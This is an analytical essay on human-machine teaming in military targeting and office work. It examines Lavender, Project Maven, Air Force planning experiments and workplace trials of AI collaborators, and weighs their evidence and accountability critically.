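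The cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' results, but the study can't establish this because the cadets volunteered, took part three years after the comparison group, and learn about AI in their courses. They were no better than the comparison group at accepting correct advice.

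These experiments are only a partial guide to Lavender. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and nobody punished them for rejecting it. According to Abraham's sources, an officer saw the software's answer first and had instructions to accept it. An officer who obeys such an instruction may have no faith in the software. Kahn and colleagues write that if an army's procedures require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders, not the operator's automation bias.

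### What an officer needs in order to refuse

A decision is formally human if the rules require a person to approve it. It is human in practice only if that person also has the time, information and authority to recognise a bad recommendation and stop it.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the time allowed for a bank alert in the earlier example, it would take 103 officers a month of 20 six-hour days. That is a lot of officers, but not an impossible number for an army whose targeting centre had hundreds of officers and soldiers, according to Kochavi. Confirming that somebody is a militant may well take longer than reviewing a bank alert. Still, one source told Abraham that the army did not want to spend officers' time on junior militants, so the reviews seem to have been short partly because of the army's priorities.

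More time would have helped only if officers used it to look at evidence. Suppose 100 marked people are all men and ten are marked by mistake. An officer who checks only their sex cannot tell the ten from the other 90, whether he spends 20 seconds or an hour, so he can only approve all 100 or reject all 100. In practice, the person who decided that 90 per cent was accurate enough has already made that choice for him. According to Abraham's sources, the army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked somebody. If the army's description is right, analysts examined the evidence independently and could pick out individual mistakes.

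Standing is the hardest of these to judge from outside. The sources said that when Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers had to treat that much like an order. The senior officer recalled his superiors demanding, "Bring us more targets." A soldier in the targeting centre told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Someone judged this way loses credit for every target he rejects and gets none for preventing a death. The ambulance dispatcher whose managers discipline her for cancelling recommendations is in the same position.

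The army's records could settle much of the argument if they showed how long analysts spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how many names they removed. A low rejection rate alone would not settle it, because either accurate software or careless reviewers could produce one.

### Software or commanders

Schwarz argues in *Gaza war* that the reports about Lavender show that autonomous warfare has already arrived. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, who teaches international relations at King's College London, told +972 Magazine that he was struck by the "degree of autonomy and reliability" the army gave the technology. If the officers' account is accurate, there is a good case for this view, because for many of the people on the list, no officer had independently concluded that the person was a militant. The software selected them, in the weak sense in which AlphaGo selected its moves,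 and the approval that followed did little to change the result.

Other experts in the same article put the responsibility on people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said how an army uses such systems comes down to "human decisions". The technology journalist Brian Merchant said AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and more careless.

The sources described many decisions that people made, rather than software. In earlier wars, they said, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but after 7 October it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing. Commanders accepted an error rate of 10 per cent and let officers skip reviewing the evidence. Two sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another described a directive for attacks on homes, called "Collateral Damage 5", which let officers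 attack any target where they expected five or fewer civilian deaths.

Both views can be right, because they concern different parts of the decision. Commanders chose what kind of person the army would kill and how certain it had to be, and the software worked out who fitted the description. If the sources are right, the process no longer included a person's judgement about each individual. The commanders were still leading, but the officer at the screen was closer to the people in a minotaur, where a machine directs humans.

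It is therefore misleading to answer criticism by saying that a human approved every strike. That may be true, but it draws attention to the person with the least influence over the result. Blaming the machine is also misleading, because it leaves out the commanders who set the threshold and decided what would happen to the people who scored above it.

One officer defended the arrangement, telling Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His concern is reasonable, since grief and anger can distort a person's judgement. But to show that Lavender did better, the army would need the error rate of officers using the older method in the same weeks. Even a good result would support only the use of software to identify militants, not the bombing of militants at home with their families.

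People who would never approve a strike made some of the targeting decisions before the war. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. This made other civil defence workers with similar phone habits more likely to appear on the list. An officer who checked only that the target was a man would not have noticed that he was a civil defence worker.

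## The littoral combat ship and Task Force Dragon: who is on the team

King's chapter on human-machine teaming includes two American cases in which, as in Gaza, the team included more than the operator and the machine. The US Navy expected automation to replace much of the littoral combat ship's crew, but some of the work moved to other people. At the army headquarters that helped Ukraine find Russian targets in 2022, soldiers depended on a software company to develop and adapt the programs they used.

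### A ship with a crew of 40

The littoral combat ship is a fast, fairly small warship for coastal waters. The first, USS *Freedom*, entered service in 2008. The Navy planned a core crew of about 40, compared with roughly 200 on an older frigate, because sensors and remote controls would do much of the routine watch-keeping. About 15 specialists would join them with the equipment for a particular mission, such as hunting mines.

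Along with automation, the plan relied on staff ashore and contractors to do much of the maintenance and paperwork that sailors normally do. The crew still had too much to do, even after the Navy added ten sailors to the core crew before *Freedom* left for Singapore in 2013. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2014 that the sailors had slept only about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. If all that lost sleep went into work, the extra hours worked by the 50 sailors equalled the work of about eight more people on 12-hour days.

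In 2016 the Navy decided to merge the core crew and the mission specialists into one crew of 70, just over a quarter more than the original 40 core crew and 15 specialists combined. The new crew was still much smaller than a frigate's, so automation and moving work ashore did reduce the number of people at sea. Whether they saved labour overall depends on the hours that shore staff and contractors worked, which a crew count doesn't include.

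Johnson and Vera describe a wider pattern that they call the "autonomy paradox", a term from earlier writers. The US Department of Defense invested in autonomy, and its operating costs rose instead of falling. Johnson and Vera argue that a machine that works badly with people can need more staff, training and expertise. Pilots, for example, usually take longer to learn more advanced airliners than earlier ones.

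Planners can easily underestimate this work because a list of tasks doesn't include everything that people do for each other. Johnson and Vera distinguish the help that a job strictly requires from "opportunistic" help, such as a warning about something unexpected. For example, a sailor walking past a pump may notice that it sounds wrong, even though nobody is assigned to listen to it. A small crew has fewer people to notice such things. Successful help also often goes unrecorded. Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five, and accident statistics include none of those flights.

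King counts the ship as another case of hidden labour, whereas Johnson and Vera's remedy is to design better machines. Better design might well have given *Freedom*'s crew more sleep, but the ship would still have needed people ashore to maintain it.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video automatically. Robert Work, the chief advocate of the Third Offset, set it up and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes it as a decision-support system.

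The XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that specialises in rapid deployment, developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A typical targeting sequence runs as follows.

1. A satellite or drone takes an image of the ground.
2. Computer-vision algorithms mark objects that look like missile launchers, towed guns, radars or ships.
3. The marks appear on a shared map. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the whole staff receives them in real time, including the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts.
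4. The staff check what each object is and where it is, remove anything they may not lawfully attack, and rank the rest.
5. Maven carries the request up the chain of command, and somebody with the authority to do so approves or refuses it.
6. The staff assign the target to a unit with a suitable weapon, and the unit fires.
7. Analysts assess the damage and store the result in Maven.

The image-recognition AI is used in the second step. Much of the rest is software that passes requests from desk to desk, which staff used to do by hand, with many delays and chances for error. This software may account for much of the time saved. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported in 2024 that the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to one of its generals.

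Maven's users had a way to correct its mistakes, and the RUSI study of Gaza did not find one in the Israeli system. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, told the developers, and worked with them to improve it. At other times, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. They had the authority to reject the machine's output and knew whom to call about problems.

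### The headquarters in Wiesbaden

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent a forward headquarters to Wiesbaden in Germany, while its main headquarters in North Carolina provided support. King's book calls the group Task Force Dragon, while *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024), an earlier article on the same operation, calls it Security Assistance Group-Ukraine. The group organised training and supplies for the Ukrainian army and helped it find Russian targets.

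The corps's commanders had been preparing for this kind of work. Erik Kurilla, who led the corps until 2022, had used Maven's techniques in Afghanistan and wanted the corps to become the army's first "AI-enabled Corps". His successor, Christopher Donahue, had learned about Maven in the Pentagon. Donahue set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians, and hired Jared Summers, a former technology and data chief at the oil company Exxon, as the corps's chief technology officer.

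Even with these additions, King writes, the corps lacked the expertise to organise all its data or write the algorithms to process it. It relied on Palantir, which Thiel co-founded in 2003 after PayPal's work on fraud. Special operations units had started buying Palantir's software by 2010, and by 2011 more than three dozen special operations and Marine units were using it. Many soldiers found it easier to use than the Army's own system, but over the next three years the Army refused requests for it from at least 17 brigades.

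Palantir engineers worked with the corps in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad, and Probasco interviewed some of them. At exercises, her team watched engineers from the software companies teach soldiers to use the system and collect complaints about it. The developers then released changes in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that would test them. The table shows how the work around the corps's version of Maven was divided.

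| People | What they did |
|---|---|
| Commanders | Set the aim and judged progress by how efficiently the corps found targets |
| Analysts and artillery officers | Checked the algorithms' output and chose targets |
| Chief technology officer and data cell | Helped the headquarters organise and use its data |
| Palantir engineers | Trained soldiers, collected their complaints and changed the software |
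| ECS Federal, a contractor | Recruited other software companies and replaced them when needed |
| MORSE Corporation, a contractor | Tested the system continuously |

The table omits the Ukrainians, who did the fighting. King quotes a December 2022 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which describes a command post outside Ukraine that processed secret intelligence and sent enemy locations to Ukrainian commanders. According to the column, Ukraine also ran its own smaller system on the same Palantir platform. An artillery officer in Ukraine therefore depended on analysts he might never meet and on their software.

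### The strike during Gerasimov's visit

King's main example of what this arrangement achieved is also the least certain part of his account. He writes that on 1 May 2022 Ukraine struck a Russian headquarters near Izyum while General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior officer, was visiting. According to King, the strike killed another general, Andrei Simonov, and about twenty staff officers, and shrapnel hit Gerasimov in the thigh. He thinks the Americans probably helped find the target, but says only that it "seems possible" that the corps helped locate Gerasimov himself.

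The injury is unconfirmed. American officials told the *New York Times* later in 2022 that they had kept Gerasimov's travel plans from the Ukrainians, for fear of widening the war, and that the Ukrainians had found out anyway. If so, the strike is a poor example of American targeting. King says Ukraine probably used a HIMARS rocket launcher, but the United States did not announce that it would send any until a month after the strike.

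The strike is therefore not proof that Maven or Palantir found Gerasimov. The evidence about how the corps organised its headquarters is unaffected, because Probasco's interviews support it independently.

### Military-tech teaming

King concludes from Task Force Dragon that "this is not human-machine teaming but military-tech teaming." He uses the latter term for mixed teams of soldiers and civilian technicians who use AI software and keep changing it. He considers this new group of experts the important innovation and the software a tool they share.

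His account of the British Army's work in Liverpool in late 2020 gives the clearest picture of such a team. About 2,000 soldiers from 8 Engineer Brigade came to help the city test its residents for Covid. They first put test sites wherever the council already had access. Two soldiers in their twenties who specialised in maps then worked with university researchers and health staff to find better places.

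The soldiers combined health records with measurements of the virus in waste water, which showed where people were infected even if nobody had tested them. They also mapped the people who had gone longest without a test site within a 15-minute walk. The map showed that the early sites had favoured the "worried well and the affluent", while infections were concentrated in poor, crowded districts. The soldiers moved sites in response, and calculated walking distances along streets instead of in straight lines.

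King interviewed the brigade's commander, one of the two map specialists and Iain Buchan, the professor who led the work on the health data system. Buchan recalled, "It felt like one team." Its members had agreed on a goal, and they overcame the health service's initial reluctance to share data with the army largely because they trusted each other. Klein and colleagues would call this a Basic Compact.

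King also reports that the brigade did not routinely use machine learning. Liverpool therefore shows that a mixed team can matter more than the software, but not that AI creates the need for one. Armies have long brought in civilian specialists when they lacked a skill. Wiesbaden seems new because the specialists' product kept changing during the operation, so the army still needed them after they delivered it.

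The evidence about Wiesbaden is thinner. King's book draws on conversations with 126 people in the armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies of Britain, the United States and Israel. But his 2024 article cites only one interview of his own about the corps, with an American Air Force general, and otherwise relies on published accounts. Many of the people he spoke to for the book belonged to the partnerships he was studying, and may have had reasons to describe them favourably. Ukraine is not among the three countries, so an argument about overlooked people includes little about how Ukrainian officers saw the arrangement.

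Supporters of teaming describe the same software differently. A commentary from the Atlantic Council (2023), an American think tank, counts Project Maven as human-machine teaming, on the grounds that the term should cover algorithms without a physical form as well as drones. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an analyst works with the software and also with its engineers. King's term is more useful to a commander deciding whom to hire, but less useful to a designer deciding what the analyst should see when the algorithm is unsure, which is the kind of question Johnson and Vera's approach addresses.

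In the corps, good design seems to have come from teamwork between people. Probasco thinks contact between soldiers and developers probably led to Maven's intuitive interface and its fit with the staff's usual procedures. When the weather made the algorithm's results worse, soldiers and engineers fixed the problem together.

### Twenty people or two thousand

King's argument suggests that AI brings more people into targeting, but Probasco's account appears to contradict this. In Probasco's account, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an American cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in the country's history.

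This would be a remarkable saving, but Probasco doesn't report how many targets each cell handled or how many mistakes it made. Her study draws on interviews with people who built, used or managed Maven, and on a visit to one exercise. The corps showed its performance in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, while the older cell worked in a real war. For a fair comparison, both cells would need to handle the same targets and have their errors counted.

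A fair comparison would also have to count the same kinds of worker. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024) page summarises the result as a saving of two thousand "servicemembers", a word that leaves out the companies' employees. Probasco identified at least 21 private companies that had worked on Maven, and her interviewees suggested there might have been as many as 70. To cancel out a saving of 1,980 people, each company would have had to keep about 94 people working for this one cell if there were 21 companies, or about 28 if there were 70. That seems unlikely, especially as almost half of the companies Probasco identified had fewer than 500 employees.

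So the hidden labour probably doesn't cancel the saving, and the older cell relied on contractors too. Software also spreads its makers' work over many users. An algorithm that recognises radars can serve ten headquarters with little more work than serving one, although each may need help to adapt it. King is right that the 20 people could not have done their job without outside experts, but that doesn't mean the job took more people in total.

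The saving also depends on what commanders do with the extra speed. Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to attack a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person per target, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At 20 minutes per target, the time allowed for a bank alert in the earlier example, the army would need 333 people working at once. A cell of 20 can reach the goal only if most decisions are very easy or people elsewhere have already done the checking.

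### Maven in 2026

The corps was still holding Scarlet Dragon exercises in December 2025. The Department of War reported that participants at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tested drones and counter-drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven.

By March 2026 the American military had used Maven in combat together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to an essay from Georgia Tech (2026), the military used the two systems to find and rank targets in Iran and Venezuela. The essay cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, thanks in part to AI. That is about 42 an hour, far below the army's goal for decisions, but it may not reflect the rate of decisions, since planners could have chosen many of the targets before the war and rejected others. The number of strikes also doesn't show how many people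 checked each target or how often they were wrong.

The essay, by an international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argues that the United States could use AI this way only after decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. This supports King's view that buying the software is not enough to give an army the capability.

Maven's standing within the Pentagon has also changed. When Probasco wrote in 2024, part of the original project had secure funding, but the corps's version did not. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon was pushing to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which would give it a regular place in the budget, and to expand its role across the military's combatant commands.

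The expansion could help settle the argument about staffing. If King is right that military-tech teams are essential, each new headquarters will need its own engineers, or at least quick access to them. If a small central group can maintain Maven for everybody, the arrangement in Wiesbaden may have been just a stage in the software's development. Outsiders could tell which is true only if the Pentagon published how many contractors work with each command and how many soldiers are in its targeting cells.

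### Private influence and the status of civilians

An army that depends on a company's engineers gives the company some power over its operations. King's book cites Starlink, a private satellite internet service so important to Ukraine's forces that its owner gained political influence over the war. Palantir is in a somewhat similar position. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it an often controversial symbol of how technology companies and armed forces work together, and The Insider reports that Ukraine has effectively become its largest testing ground for military AI. A company can sell what it learns in a war to other customers.

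Probasco views the companies more favourably. Some worked on Maven before they had a signed contract, and some lost money on it. She concludes that a sense of mission and an interest in hard technical problems, as well as profit, motivated them. But companies can also work at a loss to win later business, and small ones can rarely afford to. The army reduced its dependence on any one company by sometimes giving the same task to competing suppliers, but this is harder once thousands of soldiers have learned one company's interface.

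Companies also have an interest in exaggerating what their software did. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, Thiel claimed Palantir had been essential in finding him. King says its part was small at most. Most of the credit belonged to intelligence officers, so commanders need independent tests before they accept a supplier's account of a success.

Another objection concerns responsibility. The Jacobin review of King's book argues that corporate software diffuses accountability, while armies keep just enough formal human control to deflect blame. *Algorithmic Warfare*, an earlier academic critique, argued that Project Maven would make American targeting worse while leaving it politically and legally unaccountable. Replacing "human-machine" with "military-tech" doesn't answer these objections. If an engineer changes an algorithm and a commander then approves a wrong target,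 investigators could struggle to hold either of them to account without a record of the change, who authorised it and what the commander knew about it.

The engineers may be at risk. King writes that armies are in effect bringing civilian contractors into the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* also points to the precarious position of civilian technology workers in his account. The laws of war protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

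Writing general-purpose software at an office in California would not normally count as direct participation in hostilities, but helping a targeting cell locate a particular headquarters for an imminent strike might. Much of the work at Wiesbaden probably fell between these cases, such as when an engineer improved an algorithm that analysts would use the next day on targets not yet chosen. The difference matters to the engineer because an enemy may lawfully attack a civilian who is taking a direct part. The enemy may also prosecute a captured civilian merely for fighting, which it may not do to a captured soldier.

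## Trials that gave AI a colleague's role

King credits the work in Wiesbaden to soldiers and engineers, with the software as their shared tool. Other researchers have tried giving a machine a position that a person would normally hold. Their trials measure three outcomes: the quantity and quality of the group's output, its coordination (how well members share information and fit their work together), and whether people regard the machine as a colleague.

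A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A new program might help an ambulance service reach patients sooner even though the dispatchers hate it, or the dispatchers might come to like a program that makes no difference to response times.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a team. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines a team as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that people and AI must keep coordinating as they plan, revise and evaluate the work. Chen and colleagues also cite a review of 76 studies, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work.

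### A synthetic pilot and a card game

The US Office of Naval Research supported an early trial that made a machine one of three crew members. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) had crews fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator knew the route and its restrictions, the pilot controlled height and speed, and the photographer needed the right height and speed to get a usable picture. They communicated by typed messages, and it took all three to photograph a target.

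Ten crews had a volunteer as pilot, ten had a computer model, and ten had an experimenter practiced in coordinating a crew. Volunteers filled the other two seats. Over a whole mission, crews with the computer pilot scored about as well as those with a volunteer pilot, but they dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did best.

The machine roughly matched a novice on output but was weaker at coordination, because it rarely gave its crewmates information before they asked for it. With only ten crews of each kind, the trial could have missed a modest difference in mission scores.

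"Teammate" had an exact meaning here. Whoever had the pilot's role had to give two other people certain facts at certain times, and the researchers could check whether that happened. This answers, at least for one crew and one task, De Winter and Dodou's complaint that nobody can test theories of team play.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compared teams' scores with players' preferences in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Hints are limited, so a player has to work out why a partner gave one hint rather than another.

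In the study, 29 people played with two AI partners without knowing which was which. One followed rules that people had written, and the other had learned by playing many games, using a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based one, which they found easier to understand and trust.

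Scores with the two partners were similar, but the players preferred one of them. That preference matters if users can choose whether to use a system, as the F-16 pilots who switched off their anti-crash software could. The study doesn't show that the preferred partner was better at the game, though with 29 players it could have missed a small difference.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

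In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI for the staff who direct air battles, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) describes the first as a chance for operators and software developers to build prototypes together. The next two experiments produced the figures the Air Force has publicised most.

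DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six company teams and one military team took part. The developers watched crews do the task without help, then had two weeks to build tools for them. Final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality.

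DASH 3, held that September, required whole courses of action, meaning planned sequences of moves. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. The table gives the figures officials quoted for each experiment.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time | 16 minutes | about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: options | 3 | 10 |
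| DASH 3: time | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: valid plans | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

Robert Claude, a Space Force general, gave the DASH 2 figures to the defence news site The War Zone for its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But according to the official release, the software produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. The two accounts may refer to different tools or different ways of counting, but their figures are too far apart for either to be treated as the result of the experiment.

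More options are useful only if somebody can tell which are good. Two companies each produced over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the 300 options for one problem, three times as long as the crews took to do the job themselves. The software could rank the options, but the officer would then depend on the ranking.

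The quality of the DASH 2 options was mixed. According to the official release, the software was about as accurate as people, and one algorithm produced valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time. The release predicts that an adjusted version would have exceeded 90 per cent. The general told The War Zone that some options were not viable, for example because the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud.

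DASH 3 measured whether plans were "viable and tactically valid". Henley's article for the Air Force, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the percentages but doesn't identify the judges, their criteria or the number of plans. Readers therefore can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from software, which could have affected their verdicts.

The weather may also have caused the software fewer problems than it would in practice. The simulation could not fully model it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 is therefore a weak test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake the general described.

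Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but people often forgot what was in them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. Some of the credit for the 97 per cent therefore belongs to the developers, just as King wants to credit AlphaGo's engineers.

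The headline comparison also favors the tools, because it sets the best of them against the typical human result. Generating plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Despite the experiment's name, the 97 and 48 per cent figures compare the software with people and don't measure how well the two work together. They are evidence that one tool planned well under these conditions. To test complementarity, the Air Force would also need to measure the share of plans that were valid after officers had edited the software's drafts. That share could be below 97 per cent if the edits made some valid plans invalid.

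Participants described the software differently. A Canadian captain, Dennis Williams, spoke of "machine teammates". Ashley Nguyen, an American lieutenant who had begun as a sceptic, called it "a helpful tool" and said that some of its plans were about 80 per cent of a solution. Her trust grew as she saw what it could do, which is a good reason to trust equipment as well as people. The timings and percentages hold whether the software is considered a teammate or a tool.

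### The Air Force's 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a larger experiment called MASH, and Space Force personnel took part. Data analysis was still under way when Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes him as saying that different AI tools could work together to speed up the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. His comment about the tools working together doesn't establish how well they worked with people.

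A later DASH experiment put a member of the Space Force in charge of a crew that included Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources. Measuring workload as well as speed and accuracy is useful because a crew can plan quickly while close to exhaustion. But the article gives no workload scores for crews with and without the software.

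The Department of War says the same exercise validated the idea that the basic challenges of command are the same in every domain. A crew drawn from two services is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The plainest use of "team" in these experiments came from Major Erik Murdock of the Space Force, who called the people from the two services "a single, cohesive team".

### One person with AI, or two people

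Office trials have tested more directly whether AI can stand in for a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed new product ideas for their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

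Expert judges then rated the ideas. The table shows the ideas' average quality compared with those of one person working without AI, in standard deviations, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses.

| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with the chatbot did about as well as two people without it. When both had AI, pairs did little better on average than individuals, though they were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked in the top tenth. People with AI also finished 12 to 17 per cent faster than one person without it.

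The chatbot also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have known. Researchers working without it tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced a more balanced mixture when they used it. This may be the study's most practical finding for people who can't easily consult a specialist such as a chemist.

Participants who used AI reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can provide some of the emotional benefits of teamwork. But the participants may simply have enjoyed using a new tool, as people often do when it helps them finish early. They typed requests to a chatbot that took on no commitments to them, so calling it a "teammate" is the researchers' interpretation, not something they tested.

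The design included people working alone, so it can show that the chatbot improved people's work, but it can't test complementarity because no group's ideas came from the AI alone.

### The advertising experiment

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more of a colleague's abilities. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent, and didn't tell them which they had. Each pair spent up to 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a screen where both could send messages, write text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, a program prompted the agent, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act or wait. The agent could do almost everything a person could, but only people could submit an advertisement.

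People with an AI partner each submitted 50 per cent more advertisements than people in human pairs. From the study's totals, this works out at roughly 5.8 for a person with AI and 3.8 for each person in a human pair. A human pair together still submitted more than one person with AI, at about 7.6.

Ju and Aral note that they had no group of people working alone, which makes the 50 per cent difference hard to interpret. Someone with no partner might also have made 5.8 advertisements, if the main benefit was not having to discuss each one with another person. The rules may have added to the difference, because both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with the AI needed nobody else's agreement.

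The quality differences were smaller. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Those made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and the raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The texts made with AI were also more similar to one another. That may not matter for a single advertisement, but it would matter to an agency that has to offer a client several different ideas.

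Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and attracted 7,546 clicks. Those made with AI did not differ significantly from those made without it in how often people clicked, what a click cost, or how long people spent reading the report afterwards. The data are compatible with a click rate anywhere from about 6 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher for the advertisements made with AI.

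Ju and Aral stress their estimate that better text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. Since roughly 0.14 per cent of views led to a click, that is about 14 extra clicks per million views. They did not randomly assign text quality, so something else about the better-written advertisements could explain the extra clicks. A company deciding whether to use this system should give more weight to the lack of a detectable difference overall and to the staff hours each advertisement took.

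### Instructions and small talk

The experiment recorded the partners' coordination in unusual detail, including 182,607 messages. People with AI partners sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text. The AI did 58 per cent of the writing. People working with AI also gave more instructions and made fewer efforts to build a relationship, such as apologising for a delay.

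People also adjusted how much they handed over as they saw the results. In the minutes after they praised the AI's work, its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher. Praise had no similar significant effect in human pairs, where asking a partner to do more than half the work might seem unfair.

The kind of conversation associated with good results differed between human and AI partners. Human pairs that had more personal conversation tended to produce more advertisements. Among people working with AI, a higher share of personal messages was associated with lower ratings for both text and images, while a higher share of messages about the task was associated with higher ratings.

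Lou and colleagues argue that many people hesitate to accept AI as a genuine team member and so use it too little. They advise people to think of AI as an active partner. In the advertising experiment, people used the AI heavily while giving it instructions, which is compatible with thinking of it as a tool. But some of the instructions sounded like teamwork, such as a proposal to split the headline and the image between the person and the AI.

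This evidence doesn't show which attitude works better, because people chose their own style. Someone who already knew how to write an advertisement may have chatted less and given more instructions. Ju and Aral suggest telling some people that their partner is an AI and leaving others to guess. A trial could go further and test the word itself by giving everyone the same software but calling it a "teammate" for some and a "tool" for others, which none of the trials described here did.

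Ju and Aral asked participants afterwards whether they believed their partner had been an AI. Of those with an AI partner, 94.5 per cent recognised it. The researchers counted undecided participants as believing their partner was an AI, and by that measure only 57.4 per cent of those with a human partner were correct. People who recognised the AI sent it a higher share of messages about the task than those who did not, but this comparison relies on the few who failed to recognise it.

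Recognising that a partner is an AI is also different from regarding it as a colleague, since people can feel loyal to a partner they know is software or resent one they believe is human. Lou and colleagues, who favour treating AI as a team member, accept that it "cannot be entirely responsible" for decisions. In the experiment, the person had to submit every advertisement, so the division of responsibility was clear whatever they thought of their partner.

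The agent used a model from August 2024, which is now far behind the best systems, and newer models may well have closed the gap in images. The difference between giving instructions and negotiating may last longer, because it depends partly on people not having to worry about a machine's feelings.

### When AI writes and people review

Most of these trials lasted less than a day or, in the Air Force's case, about two weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

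The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, given how much developers were using it by April 2026. The developers chose when to start, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Averaged over all the months since each developer started, the estimated gain ranges from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the method, and the two lowest estimates could be due to chance.

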